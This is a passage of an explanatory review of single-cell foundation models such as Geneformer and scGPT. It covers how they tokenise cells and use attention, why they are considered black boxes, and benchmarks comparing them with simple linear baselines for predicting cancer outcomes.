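# Trust and interpretability in single-cell foundation models for clinical use

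## What single-cell foundation models do and why they are called black boxes

A single-cell foundation model is a large neural network that researchers pretrain on the gene activity of millions of individual cells and then adapt to several tasks, such as naming cell types, recognising diseased cells or predicting how cells will respond to a drug. Most of these models are transformers, the design also used in chatbots. *Single-cell foundation models* (Baek, Song and Lee, 2025) dates the early attempts to around 2022 and explains that developers treat a cell like a sentence and its genes like words. The best-known models include Geneformer, from a group now at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco; scGPT, from the University of Toronto; and Cell2Sentence, from Yale University and Google.

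Medicine has good reason to be interested in single-cell foundation models. A tumour contains many kinds of cell, and a treatment may fail because of a small population that averaging over the whole sample can hide. But people need a reason to trust a result that could change a patient's treatment, and nobody can tell from a model's parameters why it gave a particular cell a particular label. How much this matters depends largely on what happens inside the model and on its intended use.

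### Single-cell RNA sequencing

Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, but each type of cell uses a different selection of them. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, so counting the RNA molecules from each gene indicates what the cell was doing when it was collected. Older methods ground up tissue and measured all its cells together. Single-cell RNA sequencing first tags each cell's RNA with its own barcode, then produces a table of RNA counts with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. Each row is that cell's expression profile. CELLxGENE, a public collection of such tables, now holds data from over 100 million cells.

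Most entries in a single-cell gene expression table are zero. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the current version of Geneformer, which has a vocabulary of 20,271 protein-coding genes. Only a few thousand of these show up in a typical cell. Some zeros are real, since a nerve cell has little use for most of the genes that a liver cell needs. Others are due to dropout, meaning the RNA was present but the chemistry failed to catch it. The table does not distinguish between the two kinds of zero.

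Batch effects, the other persistent difficulty, are systematic differences between groups of samples caused by the laboratory, the machine or the handling of tissue. For example, one clinic may freeze its samples while another processes them fresh, or one laboratory may sequence whole cells while another sequences only nuclei, which contain less RNA. If most of the cancer samples in a study came from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, a model could separate the two groups almost perfectly using traces of the hospital, then fail on patients from a third. Statistical correction helps, but *Transformers in single-cell omics* (Szałata, Hrovatin and colleagues, 2024) points out that telling unwanted batch variation from real biology is hard and often depends on the context.

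### Turning a cell into tokens

A transformer works on units of input called tokens and represents each one as a vector of numbers called an embedding. This suits text well because words come in an order. Genes have no such order, so shuffling the columns of the table doesn't change the cell. Each gene also comes with an amount, which words lack. Single-cell transformers differ mainly in how they handle the missing order and the amounts.

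Geneformer keeps the ranking of a cell's genes and discards the amounts. Preprocessing divides each gene's expression in the cell by that gene's typical expression (the median of its non-zero values across the whole pretraining collection), then sorts the genes by the result. For example, a housekeeping gene, which all cells use heavily, might have a value of 60 in this cell and a typical value of 50, so it scores 1.2. A gene that controls other genes might have a value of only 4 but a typical value of 1, so it scores 4 and ranks higher. The model's input is this sorted list of up to 4,096 gene tokens, which is long enough to represent 93% of the cells in the collection without truncation.

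Theodoris, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology*, which introduced Geneformer, chose ranks partly because a technical fault that distorts the raw counts may leave the order of the genes largely intact. They conceded that ranking discards some of the precision of the measurement. Genes with a count of zero are left off the list. Chen and colleagues defend this by analogy with language, where a reader can take a statement as positive because it contains no negative word. The analogy has a weakness, because a gene lost to dropout is missing from the list in the same way as a gene that the cell had switched off.

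scGPT keeps expression values in a coarse form by sorting them into bins. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *scGPT*, build each token by adding together embeddings for the gene, its binned expression value and, where needed, a condition such as the batch or a perturbation (a deliberate change to the cell, for example silencing a gene). Hu and Wei (2026), in *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing*, explain that the bin edges are set separately for each cell, so that each bin holds an equal share of the genes active in it. The top bin therefore always holds the cell's most active genes, however deeply the laboratory sequenced the sample. However, binning divides a continuous quantity into artificial steps.

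Cell2Sentence represents a cell as text instead of using a special vocabulary. It lists the cell's gene names from most to least expressed and passes the list to an ordinary language model. The largest version, C2S-Scale, has 27 billion parameters and builds on Gemma, Google's family of open language models. Because the input is text, a user can add a question or a description of the tissue in plain English.

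These choices limit what later explanations can refer to. An explanation of a Geneformer output can refer to a gene's place in the list but not to the amount of its RNA, because the model does not receive that amount.

### Attention, layer by layer

Once the cell is a set of embeddings, it passes through a stack of identical layers. The central operation in each layer is attention, which updates every token using information from all the others:

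softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The layer multiplies the current embeddings by three matrices of learned parameters to produce three tables, Q, K and V, each with one row per token. A gene's rows in Q, K and V are its query, key and value, respectively. Szałata and colleagues describe the query as the information that a token seeks, the key as what the layer matches against that query, and the value as the content passed on. The product QKᵀ compares every query with every key and gives one score for each ordered pair of genes. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key vector, stops them from growing simply because the vectors are long. Softmax then turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1, by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total. Multiplying these weights by V gives each gene a weighted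 average of all the value vectors.

In the largest Geneformer, d is 64, so √d is 8. If, for example, a cell had only three genes and the query of one gene gave raw scores of 16, 8 and 0 against the three keys, dividing by 8 would leave 2, 1 and 0. Softmax would turn these into attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for that gene would then be 67% of the first value vector plus 24% of the second and 9% of the third.

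Each layer runs several such calculations side by side, with separate parameters, and each of them is an attention head. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes every token on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector that came in instead of replacing it, so a gene's original embedding travels up the stack alongside whatever attention has mixed into it. Attention weights thus describe only one of the routes by which a gene can influence the output. (Whether they are nonetheless a fair guide to which genes matter is a matter of dispute.)

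The largest Geneformer has 18 layers with 18 attention heads each, or 324 heads in total. A cell that fills all 4,096 input positions produces 4,096 × 4,096 attention weights in every head, or about 5.4 billion across all heads. By the last layer, each gene's embedding depends on all the other genes present, so the same gene has different embeddings in a heart cell and a skin cell. To get a single embedding for the whole cell, the software either averages the gene embeddings or uses the embedding of an extra token included only to represent the cell.

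### Pretraining and adaptation

All the parameters start as random numbers. Pretraining hides some of the data about a cell's genes, has the model predict it from the rest, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, which requires no expert labels. Geneformer's pretraining hides 15% of the genes in each cell, and the model predicts which of 20,271 candidate genes belongs in each gap. scGPT's pretraining hides expression values instead, and a specially designed attention mask controls which genes the model can use to predict them. To do well at either task, a model has to capture which genes tend to rise and fall together. These are correlations, so one gene can be an excellent predictor of another without having any effect on it.

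The training collections are large but omit cells that matter for medical use. Cui and colleagues used 33 million human cells from 441 studies and 51 organs or tissues, all from people without disease. Chen and colleagues assembled about 104 million cells from healthy and diseased tissue but excluded malignant cells because heavy mutation may change what a gene does. A cancer model pretrained on either collection has to learn during adaptation what is specific to cancer cells, usually from far fewer examples.

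There are two usual ways to adapt a pretrained model. The first takes less computation and keeps the model's parameters frozen. The model turns each cell into an embedding, and a small classifier, such as logistic regression, learns to predict labels from the embeddings. The second, fine-tuning, also trains some or all of the model's own parameters on the new task. A popular way to train fewer parameters is low-rank adaptation, which keeps an N × N parameter matrix fixed and learns a correction to it, the product of an N × r matrix and an r × N matrix. If N is 1,152, as in the largest Geneformer, and r is 8, for example, the correction has 18,432 trainable numbers, compared with 1.3 million in the full matrix. In *Biological Foundation Models for Complex Disease Research and Clinical Translation*, Noll-Walker and Chen (2026) think such methods suit disease studies particularly well because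 patient data sets tend to be small, and they warn that full fine-tuning may overwrite some of what the model learned in pretraining. Because fine-tuning produces a different model, a finding about the inner workings of the pretrained model may not hold for the version a clinic would use.

### What "black box" means here

Geneformer and scGPT are called black boxes even though their code and parameters are public. Anyone with a suitable computer can download them and follow every multiplication from input to output, but this does not reveal a rule that a person could read. The 316 million parameters of the largest Geneformer determine how it classifies a cell, but no single parameter or short list of parameters stands for "this gene is high, so the cell is probably diseased".

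The usual contrast to a black box is logistic regression on raw gene values. It multiplies each gene's value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. This model is transparent because a biologist can read the weights, see which genes raise a patient's score and by how much, and work out the score with a calculator. Thousands of correlated genes may make the weights hard to interpret, but the weights still fully describe how the model produces its output. Logistic regression on frozen embeddings is transparent only in its last step, because its inputs are the 1,152 numbers of an embedding, none of which corresponds to a gene.

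The alternative for an opaque model is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes afterward, such as a list of the genes that seem to have mattered most. The explanation is faithful if it identifies what the model's output actually depended on, and plausible if it looks right to an expert, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose a model labels a cell as a T cell, a kind of immune cell, and the explanation names CD3D and CD3E. Both are marker genes for T cells, meaning that biologists accept their expression as evidence of the type, so an immunologist would find the explanation plausible. Testing whether it is also faithful requires an intervention, such as removing the two genes from the input and checking whether the label changes. The result needs careful interpretation, since other T-cell genes may compensate for the missing ones. Now suppose the explanation instead names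 genes that cells switch on under stress when a technician breaks up the tissue with enzymes. An immunologist would find this explanation implausible, but it may still be faithful, in which case the laboratory has learned that its classifier responds to sample handling.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation is a problem because it gives an expert a reason to stop investigating. Even a faithful explanation describes only the model, so it can correctly identify a gene that the output depended on even though that gene plays no part in causing the disease.

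### Uses that people call clinical

Papers in this field use the word "clinical" for work at very different distances from a patient.

The most common use is research on patient samples. For example, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned scGPT on immune cells from tumours of six cancer types and tested it on cells from three other cancer types. Its precision was at least 0.7 for most cell types. This work can change what researchers believe about a disease, but no individual's treatment depends on it.

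Such results are easy to overinterpret. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned scGPT on healthy cells and then measured how often it identified the correct cell type for cells from people with multiple sclerosis. Its accuracy was about 85%. Noll-Walker and Chen describe this as accuracy in classifying disease states, but the figure does not show whether scGPT could tell who has the disease.

The models have also been used to choose drug candidates, and this has led to laboratory results. Theodoris and colleagues deleted genes from the input lists of heart muscle cells and measured how far the embeddings moved, looking for deletions that would shift cells from diseased hearts towards the healthy state. Inhibiting some of the genes they found improved contraction in heart muscle grown from stem cells. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025)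 reports a simulated screen of more than 4,000 drugs using C2S-Scale. The aim was to find a drug that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a low level of interferon, an immune signal, was already present. The model identified silmitasertib, which was then tested on human cells in the laboratory. The drug alone had no effect and low-dose interferon had a small one, but together they raised the display of immune-triggering signals by roughly 50%. Azizi and Perozzi call this an early first step that still needs further preclinical and clinical validation.

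Researchers can tolerate an opaque model in this kind of work because the experiment tests the prediction, however the model produced it. If the prediction is wrong, they lose a few weeks of lab work.

When a test result guides one patient's care, there is often no quick way to find out that it was wrong. This is also the least developed use of single-cell foundation models, and as of late 2026 none appears to be in routine diagnostic use. Noll-Walker and Chen, who reviewed the evidence model by model in September 2026, list scGPT as "not established for clinical classification". For scFoundation, a model pretrained on some 50 million cells, they cite a retrospective analysis in which its embeddings raised the correlation between predicted and measured responses to one cancer drug from 0.07 to 0.73. They note that nobody has yet shown a benefit prospectively, in patients whose outcomes were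 still unknown when the model made its prediction.

The models are only part of the reason, since the underlying measurement is not a routine test either. According to *Single-cell Transcriptomics in Autoimmune Diseases*, a review from October 2026, a sample costs substantially more than bulk RNA sequencing or standard tissue staining, results still vary between centres, and the external quality programmes that laboratory accreditation would require do not yet exist. *Multi-omics integration in malignant pleural mesothelioma*, which covers a rare cancer of the lining of the lung, describes the cost, turnaround time and sample requirements of comprehensive single-cell and spatial analysis as "incompatible with routine clinical practice". It suggests using the rich data to find a signature, then reducing that signature to a small RNA panel or a set of stains that a hospital can run. If foundation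 models reach patients this way, the test itself might be quite simple, with the opaque model used only beforehand to choose the genes. Researchers would still have to show in independent patients that the panel agrees with the original signature.

Companies and hospitals are working on the more direct route. 10x Genomics, which makes single-cell instruments, plans to build a laboratory certified under CLIA, the American rules for laboratories that test patient samples. In July, Lausanne University Hospital (2026) announced a collaboration that will study how single-cell and spatial markers could enter future clinical reports and inform the meetings where specialists decide on cancer treatment. Both are plans to gather evidence for such tests.

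### What trust can ask for

People who say they could not trust one of these models with a patient may have different failings in mind, and fixing one can leave the others unfixed.

Some people want reasons they can check. Transparent models and post-hoc explanations are meant to provide them, but a plausible explanation is not enough, for the reason given above. Checkable reasons are most useful when the model's output conflicts with the doctor's judgment, because the doctor can compare the reasons behind each, though they do not make the model more accurate.

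Others mean robustness to batch, so that the same patient gets the same answer from a different machine. Chen and colleagues tested Geneformer for this. Its gene embeddings stayed much the same across software versions, between fresh and frozen samples, and between whole cells and nuclei. Its cell embeddings also changed little with software version or freezing, but they shifted when the laboratory had sequenced nuclei, which yield fewer genes. Fine-tuning the model to recognise cell types, using only whole-cell data, largely corrected this shift. These results are encouraging but limited, because they come from the model's own developers and the tests did not compare hospitals.

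Another question is whether anyone can predict where a model will fail. On a human pancreas data set, scGPT was precise for most cell types but poor on the rarest, which had fewer than 50 training examples. A laboratory could warn users of this limit. Cell types absent from the training data are a harder problem. An ordinary classifier has to choose among the labels it knows, so it will mislabel such a cell, sometimes with high confidence, unless its makers have built in a way to abstain.

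The most basic requirement is accuracy on new patients, which is easy to overestimate in single-cell work. One patient may contribute thousands of cells. If some of them are used for training and others for testing, the test score will overstate how well the model works on new patients. A sound test holds out whole patients, preferably from another hospital, and compares the model with a simple baseline, such as logistic regression on raw gene values, trained on the same data.

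## Predicting cancer patients' outcomes: nine models against simple baselines

*Empirical Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Models for Predicting Cancer Outcomes* (Elmarakeby, Roman and colleagues at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, 2025) compared nine foundation models with three simple baselines on questions about cancer patients. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested the models on individual cells. This one tested whether they also help answer questions about the patient the cells came from. The foundation models mostly gave little advantage, and a plain list of gene values did about as well as the best of them.

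### The benchmark

The nine models were four versions of Geneformer, two of scGPT, and one each of scFoundation, SCimilarity and CellPLM. They had between 10 million and 316 million parameters. One version of Geneformer and one of scGPT had extra training on millions of cancer cells.

None of the baselines was pretrained. The simplest, highly variable genes, keeps the 4,096 genes whose expression varies most and uses their values directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the expression table into 100 weighted sums of genes, chosen to preserve as much variation as possible. The third baseline, scVI, is a small neural network that also compresses each cell to 100 numbers.

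There were six patient-level tasks, using data from breast cancer and lung adenocarcinoma:

- telling lung tumours treated with a tyrosine kinase inhibitor, a targeted drug, from untreated ones
- telling breast tumours treated with anti-PD1 immunotherapy from untreated ones, using only T cells
- telling breast tumours exposed to chemotherapy before surgery from untreated ones
- telling oestrogen-receptor-positive breast cancer from triple-negative breast cancer
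- telling exhausted T cells, which have lost much of their ability to attack, from other T cells in breast tumours
- telling early-stage from late-stage lung cancer.

The averages below cover five of the six tasks. Elmarakeby and colleagues moved the sixth, lung cancer stage, to their supplement because its scores were too unstable.

In the main comparison, each foundation model turned cells into embeddings without further training. A random forest then learned to predict the label from the embeddings or, for the baselines, from the simpler inputs. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the training data. A tree sorts cases by threshold tests, such as whether a gene's value exceeds 2.5. Each forest had 100 trees, with at most five tests in a row per tree. The evaluation used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into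 five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

They did 1,170 supervised runs (234 experiments, five times each) and 130 unsupervised runs (13 experiments, ten times each), but the runs reuse the same patients. Elmarakeby and colleagues say such data usually include a few tens of patients or fewer. With 40 patients, for example, each test set would contain eight. The test patients also come from the same studies as the training patients, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would perform at another hospital.

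### Many cells, few patients

A study of 50 patients with 2,000 cells each has 100,000 expression profiles, which is plenty for naming cell types. For predicting something about patients, however, it has only 50 examples, because all the cells from one patient share a genome and a disease, and were usually processed on the same day. *Deep learning-based integrative single-cell transcriptomic analysis of vitiligo* uses the term "pseudo-replication" for the error of counting such cells as independent evidence.

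Benjamin and Zador (2026), in *Tissueformer*, estimate how much harder it is to predict labels for patients than for single cells. With N cells and D genes, a model that labels single cells has D inputs per example and N examples, a ratio of D/N. A model that labels groups of G cells has D × G inputs per example but only N/G examples, so the ratio becomes DG²/N. By this rough measure, the difficulty grows with the square of the group size. With 20,000 genes, the ratio for the study of 50 patients is 0.2 at the level of cells and 800,000 at the level of patients. With so many inputs and so few examples, a model can easily find a pattern that fits all 50 patients by chance.

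Any patient-level method therefore has to condense the cells. Elmarakeby and colleagues tried three ways of doing so.

Majority voting classifies every cell separately and gives the patient the most common label. The method is easy to follow, but it weights all cells equally. Many cells in a treated tumour may look just like cells in an untreated one, so they may not be equally informative.

Pseudo-bulk averaging takes the mean of the embeddings or gene values across all the patient's cells and classifies that single vector. This reduces the number of inputs to the length of one vector. But a population that makes up 2% of the cells has only 2% of the weight in the average.

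In multiple-instance learning, a neural network learns how much weight each cell deserves, although only the patients have labels. Tsui, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Patient-level prediction from single-cell data using attention-based multiple instance learning*, give a common version of the calculation:

αⱼ = exp(wᵀ tanh(V zⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(wᵀ tanh(V zₖ))

s = Σⱼ αⱼ zⱼ

Here zⱼ is the vector for cell j, and the learned matrix V and vector w turn it into a single score. A softmax converts the scores into weights α, and the patient's vector s is the average of the cell vectors, weighted by α. If 20 of a patient's 1,000 cells are drug-resistant and the network scores them 4 points above the rest, each gets about 55 times (e⁴) the weight of an ordinary cell. Together, the 20 cells then supply 53% of the patient's vector, instead of the 2% they would supply under equal weighting. These weights apply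 to cells, unlike the attention weights between genes inside Geneformer or scGPT. The drawback is that the network has to learn V and w from the same few dozen patients.

The choice among these methods mattered at least as much as the choice of model. With scGPT, averaging scored 0.89, voting 0.85 and multiple-instance learning 0.80. With Geneformer, multiple-instance learning scored 0.89 and the other two 0.87. The baselines scored 0.90 with either averaging or multiple-instance learning and 0.87 with voting. (The averaging score for each family matches that of its best member, so these scores are probably best cases.) The ranking of scGPT and Geneformer therefore depends on the method, with scGPT much worse under multiple-instance learning but slightly better under averaging.

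### Too close to rank

The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of patients flagged as positive who are positive, and recall is the share of positive patients whom the model flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds, and a perfect model scores 1. Random guessing scores about the share of positive patients in the data, so 0.90 is impressive if 10% of the patients are positive but much less so if 80% are.

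With pseudo-bulk averaging, the mean scores and their standard deviations were:

| Input to the random forest | Parameters | Mean AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Highly variable genes | none | 0.90 ± 0.15 |
| scGPT, cancer version | 53 million | 0.89 ± 0.11 |
| SCimilarity | 31 million | 0.88 ± 0.10 |
| Geneformer, deepest version | 316 million | 0.87 ± 0.15 |
| scVI | small network, not pretrained | 0.87 ± 0.16 |
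| Geneformer, cancer version | 104 million | 0.86 ± 0.16 |
| Geneformer, general version of the same size | 104 million | 0.81 ± 0.18 |
| PCA | none | 0.75 ± 0.18 |

The evidence is too weak to conclude that raw genes are the best method. The top four methods scored within 0.03 of each other, while each method's score varied by 0.10 or more. Some of that variation arises because certain tasks are harder for every model, so overlapping spreads alone do not show that two methods are equal. Comparing them task by task would be fairer, but five tasks are too few. Even if one model beat another on all five, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired results, would give a p-value of 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. On the hardest task, recognising earlier chemotherapy, SCimilarity rather than raw genes had the top score, 0.79.

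The table gives no reason to expect a large gain from pretraining on tens of millions of cells. Size alone also helped little, since SCimilarity has a tenth of the parameters of the deepest Geneformer. Extra training on cancer cells seems more promising, because the cancer versions of both Geneformer and scGPT beat the general versions of the same size.

The good result for raw genes came from a model that is only partly transparent. The input is simple, but a doctor could not check the random forest's reasoning. One patient's prediction can depend on 500 threshold tests, five in each of 100 trees, on genes drawn from a pool of 4,096. The tests do refer to named genes, unlike the numbers in an embedding. Elmarakeby and colleagues used random forests and neural networks as classifiers, so their results don't show whether logistic regression would have done as well. However, Souza and Mehta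 (2026) report strong results for linear methods on other tasks in *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*.

### Where the foundation models won

Foundation models did have a clear advantage in sorting tumour cells into types without any labels. The group clustered each model's embeddings of about 41,000 cells from 31 tumours and measured how well the clusters matched the known cell types. The measure was normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the clusters are unrelated to cell type and 1 if they match it perfectly. The cancer version of scGPT scored highest, though not significantly higher than the general scGPT or CellPLM. Highly variable genes scored lowest.

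The same input was worst at grouping cells but had the highest average score for classifying patients. A likely reason is that clustering uses every gene, so thousands of irrelevant genes obscure the groups, whereas a random forest can use the labels to pick out the few genes that matter. CellPLM, by contrast, was among the best at grouping cells but had the lowest scores of the nine foundation models on the patient tasks. A laboratory therefore cannot choose a model for a patient-level test by how well it separates cell types.

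More training also helped with sorting cells. After further training on the task's own data, without labels, the smallest Geneformer beat most of the larger versions. However, the repeated runs all resampled the same 31 tumours, so the significance tests don't measure how well the ranking would hold in another cohort.

Fine-tuning the whole model with labels did not bring a similar gain for patients. It improved the smallest Geneformer on three of the five tasks and worsened it on two (p ≈ 0.88), with a 95% confidence interval of −0.11 to +0.04 for the average change in AUPRC. Fine-tuning a second-generation Geneformer made no significant difference either. This is unsurprising, because a model with at least 10 million parameters had only a few dozen labelled patients to learn from. The test may also somewhat understate the benefit of fine-tuning, because the group left out hyperparameter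 tuning and early stopping, which specialists would normally use, to keep the comparison controlled.

### Recognition and forecasting

Despite the paper's title, none of the six tasks involves forecasting what will happen to a patient. Three involve detecting a treatment that is already in the medical record. Pathologists routinely identify oestrogen-receptor-positive and triple-negative breast cancer by staining the tissue, and doctors determine a cancer's stage from scans and surgery. These tasks can reasonably test whether an embedding preserves important differences between tumours, but a hospital would gain little from a new way to get this information. The tasks may also favour classifiers that use raw genes. A single gene, ESR1, encodes the main oestrogen receptor, so a classifier given its expression level has an advantage on the subtype task.

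Tsui and colleagues studied 64 people with large B-cell lymphoma who received CAR T cells, which are a patient's own T cells engineered to attack the cancer. They tried to predict whether scans three months after the infusion would show a response, using expression profiles of 83,410 engineered cells collected before the infusion. Thirty-five patients responded, so predicting a response for everyone would have been right 55% of the time.

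A fine-tuned scGPT reached 62% accuracy. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, reached 69% on pseudo-bulk gene values. The group's own multiple-instance model, tcellMIL, did best at 72%, but only after a separate step replaced the gene values with activity scores for 154 regulons (sets of genes controlled by the same regulatory protein). On ordinary expression data, the same model reached only 53%, so its weighting of cells did not help without the regulon scores.

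These gaps also represent few patients. The difference between 72% and 69% is about two patients out of 64. The scGPT figure is even less reliable because it comes from a different split with 11 test patients, where each patient accounts for nine percentage points. tcellMIL also receives each patient's cohort label, which helps with batch effects but leaves it without a ready-made setting for a patient from a new hospital.

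*Transcriptomic Models for Immunotherapy Response Prediction Show Limited Cross-cohort Generalisability* (Liang, Chhuo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published predictors of response to immune checkpoint inhibitors on cohorts that the developers had not used. None of the nine is a single-cell foundation model, so the results are only indirect evidence about such models. COMPASS is the closest to one. It is a transformer pretrained on more than 10,000 bulk profiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data, and then fine-tuned on 15 groups of treated patients. Its AUROC on the new cohorts ranged from 0.31 to 0.55, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. PRECISE, which uses single-cell data, performed best overall, but its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.87.

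All nine models did worse than their developers had reported. One of them, NetBio, classified one cohort perfectly. Liang and colleagues regard this as a sign of overfitting, because NetBio is retrained on the cohort being tested, with one patient left out at a time. Elmarakeby and colleagues also trained and tested within cohorts, so their scores of around 0.9 could fall in the same way.

### What embeddings add to survival prediction

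*Leveraging single-cell foundation models for accurate survival outcome prediction* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. The study used scFoundation to predict how long patients would live, using 8,776 samples covering 25 cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas. scFoundation was pretrained on single cells, but these are bulk samples, which give average gene expression across a whole piece of tissue.

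For each cancer, the group picked the 1,024 genes most strongly associated with survival in the training patients and passed those genes' values to scFoundation to get an embedding. A neural network then combined the embedding with the gene values themselves and with age, sex and, where available, cancer stage. The group measured performance with the C-index. Among pairs of patients where it is clear who died first, this is the share in which the model assigned that person the higher risk, so random guessing would score 0.5.

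Combining embeddings, gene values and clinical variables gave a mean C-index of 0.724. The mean was 0.624 for embeddings alone, 0.649 for embeddings with clinical variables, and 0.681 for gene values with clinical variables, which requires no foundation model. The embeddings were therefore a poor substitute for the gene values, but adding them to the gene values and clinical variables produced a statistically significant improvement across the 25 cancers (p ≈ 0.003).

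The combined model's gain is less solid than the p-value suggests. The model did better than genes and clinical variables in 16 cancers, worse in six and the same in three. More than half of the total gain comes from three cancers: oesophageal cancer, a rare uterine cancer and melanoma of the eye. Liu and colleagues set aside 15% of patients for testing, which leaves about 28, 9 and 12 people in those three groups. The C-index for eye melanoma was a perfect 1.00, which they say to treat with caution. All the results in the table also come from one random split of the patients. The combined model scores 0.692 on an alternative version of the C-index that corrects for patients who were still alive when follow-up ended.

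The group also tried Cox models, the standard statistical method for survival, which calculate risk from a weighted sum of the inputs. With ridge regularisation, which shrinks all the weights but keeps every input, gene values scored 0.686 and embeddings 0.680. With lasso regularisation, which sets most weights to zero, embeddings scored 0.670 and gene values only 0.603. Embeddings therefore did better when the method could keep only a few inputs, but gene values with ridge had the highest of the four scores. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Benchmarking gene expression foundation models on bulk RNA-Seq data*, got a similar 0.672 from scFoundation embeddings across 14 cancers, but they report no score for raw gene values for comparison.

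An embedding computed from 1,024 gene values adds no new measurement of the patient. It can only rearrange those values to make a pattern easier to find, perhaps using gene relationships learned in pretraining. Repeating the experiment with embeddings from an untrained copy of scFoundation would test whether pretraining is responsible for the higher score. If those embeddings raised the score just as much, the benefit would come from the extra processing, not from pretraining on millions of cells.

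### More patients, and models that compare cells

The foundation models may only need more patients and a better way of combining cells. The best support for this comes from outside cancer. Benjamin and Zador built TissueFormer, which embeds each cell using the Geneformer design, then passes information between the embeddings of a donor's cells through six more transformer layers. They used it to classify blood samples from 376 people as healthy, mild COVID-19 or severe COVID-19, and kept each donor's cells together when splitting the data into training and test sets.

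In the largest of the three cohorts, with 185 donors, TissueFormer reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) of 70% using 64 cells per donor. A random forest on pseudo-bulk data got 52%, and the best of the simple methods, logistic regression on cell-type proportions, got 54%. TissueFormer's lead here was far bigger than any foundation model's lead over the gene baseline in the cancer benchmark. In the smallest cohort, with 85 donors, TissueFormer barely led, with 87% against 85% for logistic regression on pseudo-bulk data.

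But pretraining probably does not explain TissueFormer's performance. ScRAT, a transformer that also compares cells but does not build on a foundation model, did about as well, with no significant difference overall. It scored lower than TissueFormer in the largest cohort (61% against 69% with 256 cells) and higher when the researchers pooled all three cohorts (75% against 69%). Wagle, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a comparable result with about 182 COVID-19 samples in *Deep interpretable learning of sample representations for characterizing disease states*, where a simple neural network came second to their own method and ahead of scGPT embeddings.

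In a separate experiment, Benjamin and Zador tested whether pretraining helped TissueFormer identify regions of the mouse brain. With the full training set of more than a million cells, a version that started from random parameters did as well as the pretrained one. Pretraining helped only when they cut the training data to an intermediate size, below about a million cells. Pretraining may therefore help with cancer cohorts, which are small, but each patient provides only one labelled group of cells, whereas a mouse brain provides thousands.

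## Transparent linear methods against large models: where accuracy is lost and where it is not

In the cancer benchmark, a plain list of gene values did about as well as embeddings from far larger models. The usual case for opaque models is that complex models predict more accurately than transparent ones and patients are better off with accurate predictions, so a laboratory has to accept opacity to get accuracy. If that is right, results like this one should be rare.

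In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) called it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. As an example of this belief, she cited a graph from DARPA, the American military research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but has no data behind it and no units on its axes. She claimed that deep networks and logistic regression often perform about equally well after preprocessing when the data are structured and each feature is meaningful. She accepted that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision and that some high-stakes task might need a black box, though she had not yet encountered such a task.

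Rudin also objects to judging models on a fixed data set. When her group predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. The group gained more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting them, which is easier when the models are interpretable.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates a rule proposed in 2019 that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. The paper predicts that such a rule would keep black boxes out of nearly all these decisions. The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "similar" accuracy, which it does not quantify.

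Expression profiles only partly meet Rudin's condition. Every column is a named gene, but dropout and batch effects distort the values, and a cell's state may depend on combinations of many genes. Whether transparent methods lose accuracy on such data must be tested separately for each task.

### Naming cell types

Souza and Mehta, physicists at Boston University, built a linear pipeline to compete with TranscriptFormer, a family of foundation models from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The largest TranscriptFormer was trained on 112 million cells from twelve species. The main comparison used Tabula Sapiens 2.0, an atlas of human cells, and the task was to identify each cell's type within a given tissue.

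The pipeline starts by ranking the genes within each cell. If a cell has G genes and gene j has rank Rⱼ, counting from the least expressed, its new value is

Sⱼ = Φ⁻¹(Rⱼ / (G + 1))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentile into the matching point on a bell curve. With 9,999 genes, for example, the gene ranked 5,000th gets 0 and the gene ranked 8,413th gets 1. This discards the amounts of RNA and keeps their order, much as Geneformer does.

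The pipeline next selects genes by dividing each gene's variance between cell types by its variance within them (the F-statistic from analysis of variance) and keeping the 22,000 genes with the highest ratios. This filter is very mild, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes. The pipeline then rescales each gene to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and PCA compresses the 22,000 values into 220 components, each also scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Finally, logistic regression gives each cell type k a score, wₖᵀz + bₖ, where z holds the cell's 220 components, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

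A component is no more a gene than an entry in a Geneformer embedding is. The difference is that PCA is linear, so anyone can undo it. If s is the vector of rescaled gene values, U is the table of each gene's loadings on the components, and D divides each component by its standard deviation, then z = DUᵀs. The score for type k becomes

wₖᵀDUᵀs + bₖ = (UDwₖ)ᵀs + bₖ

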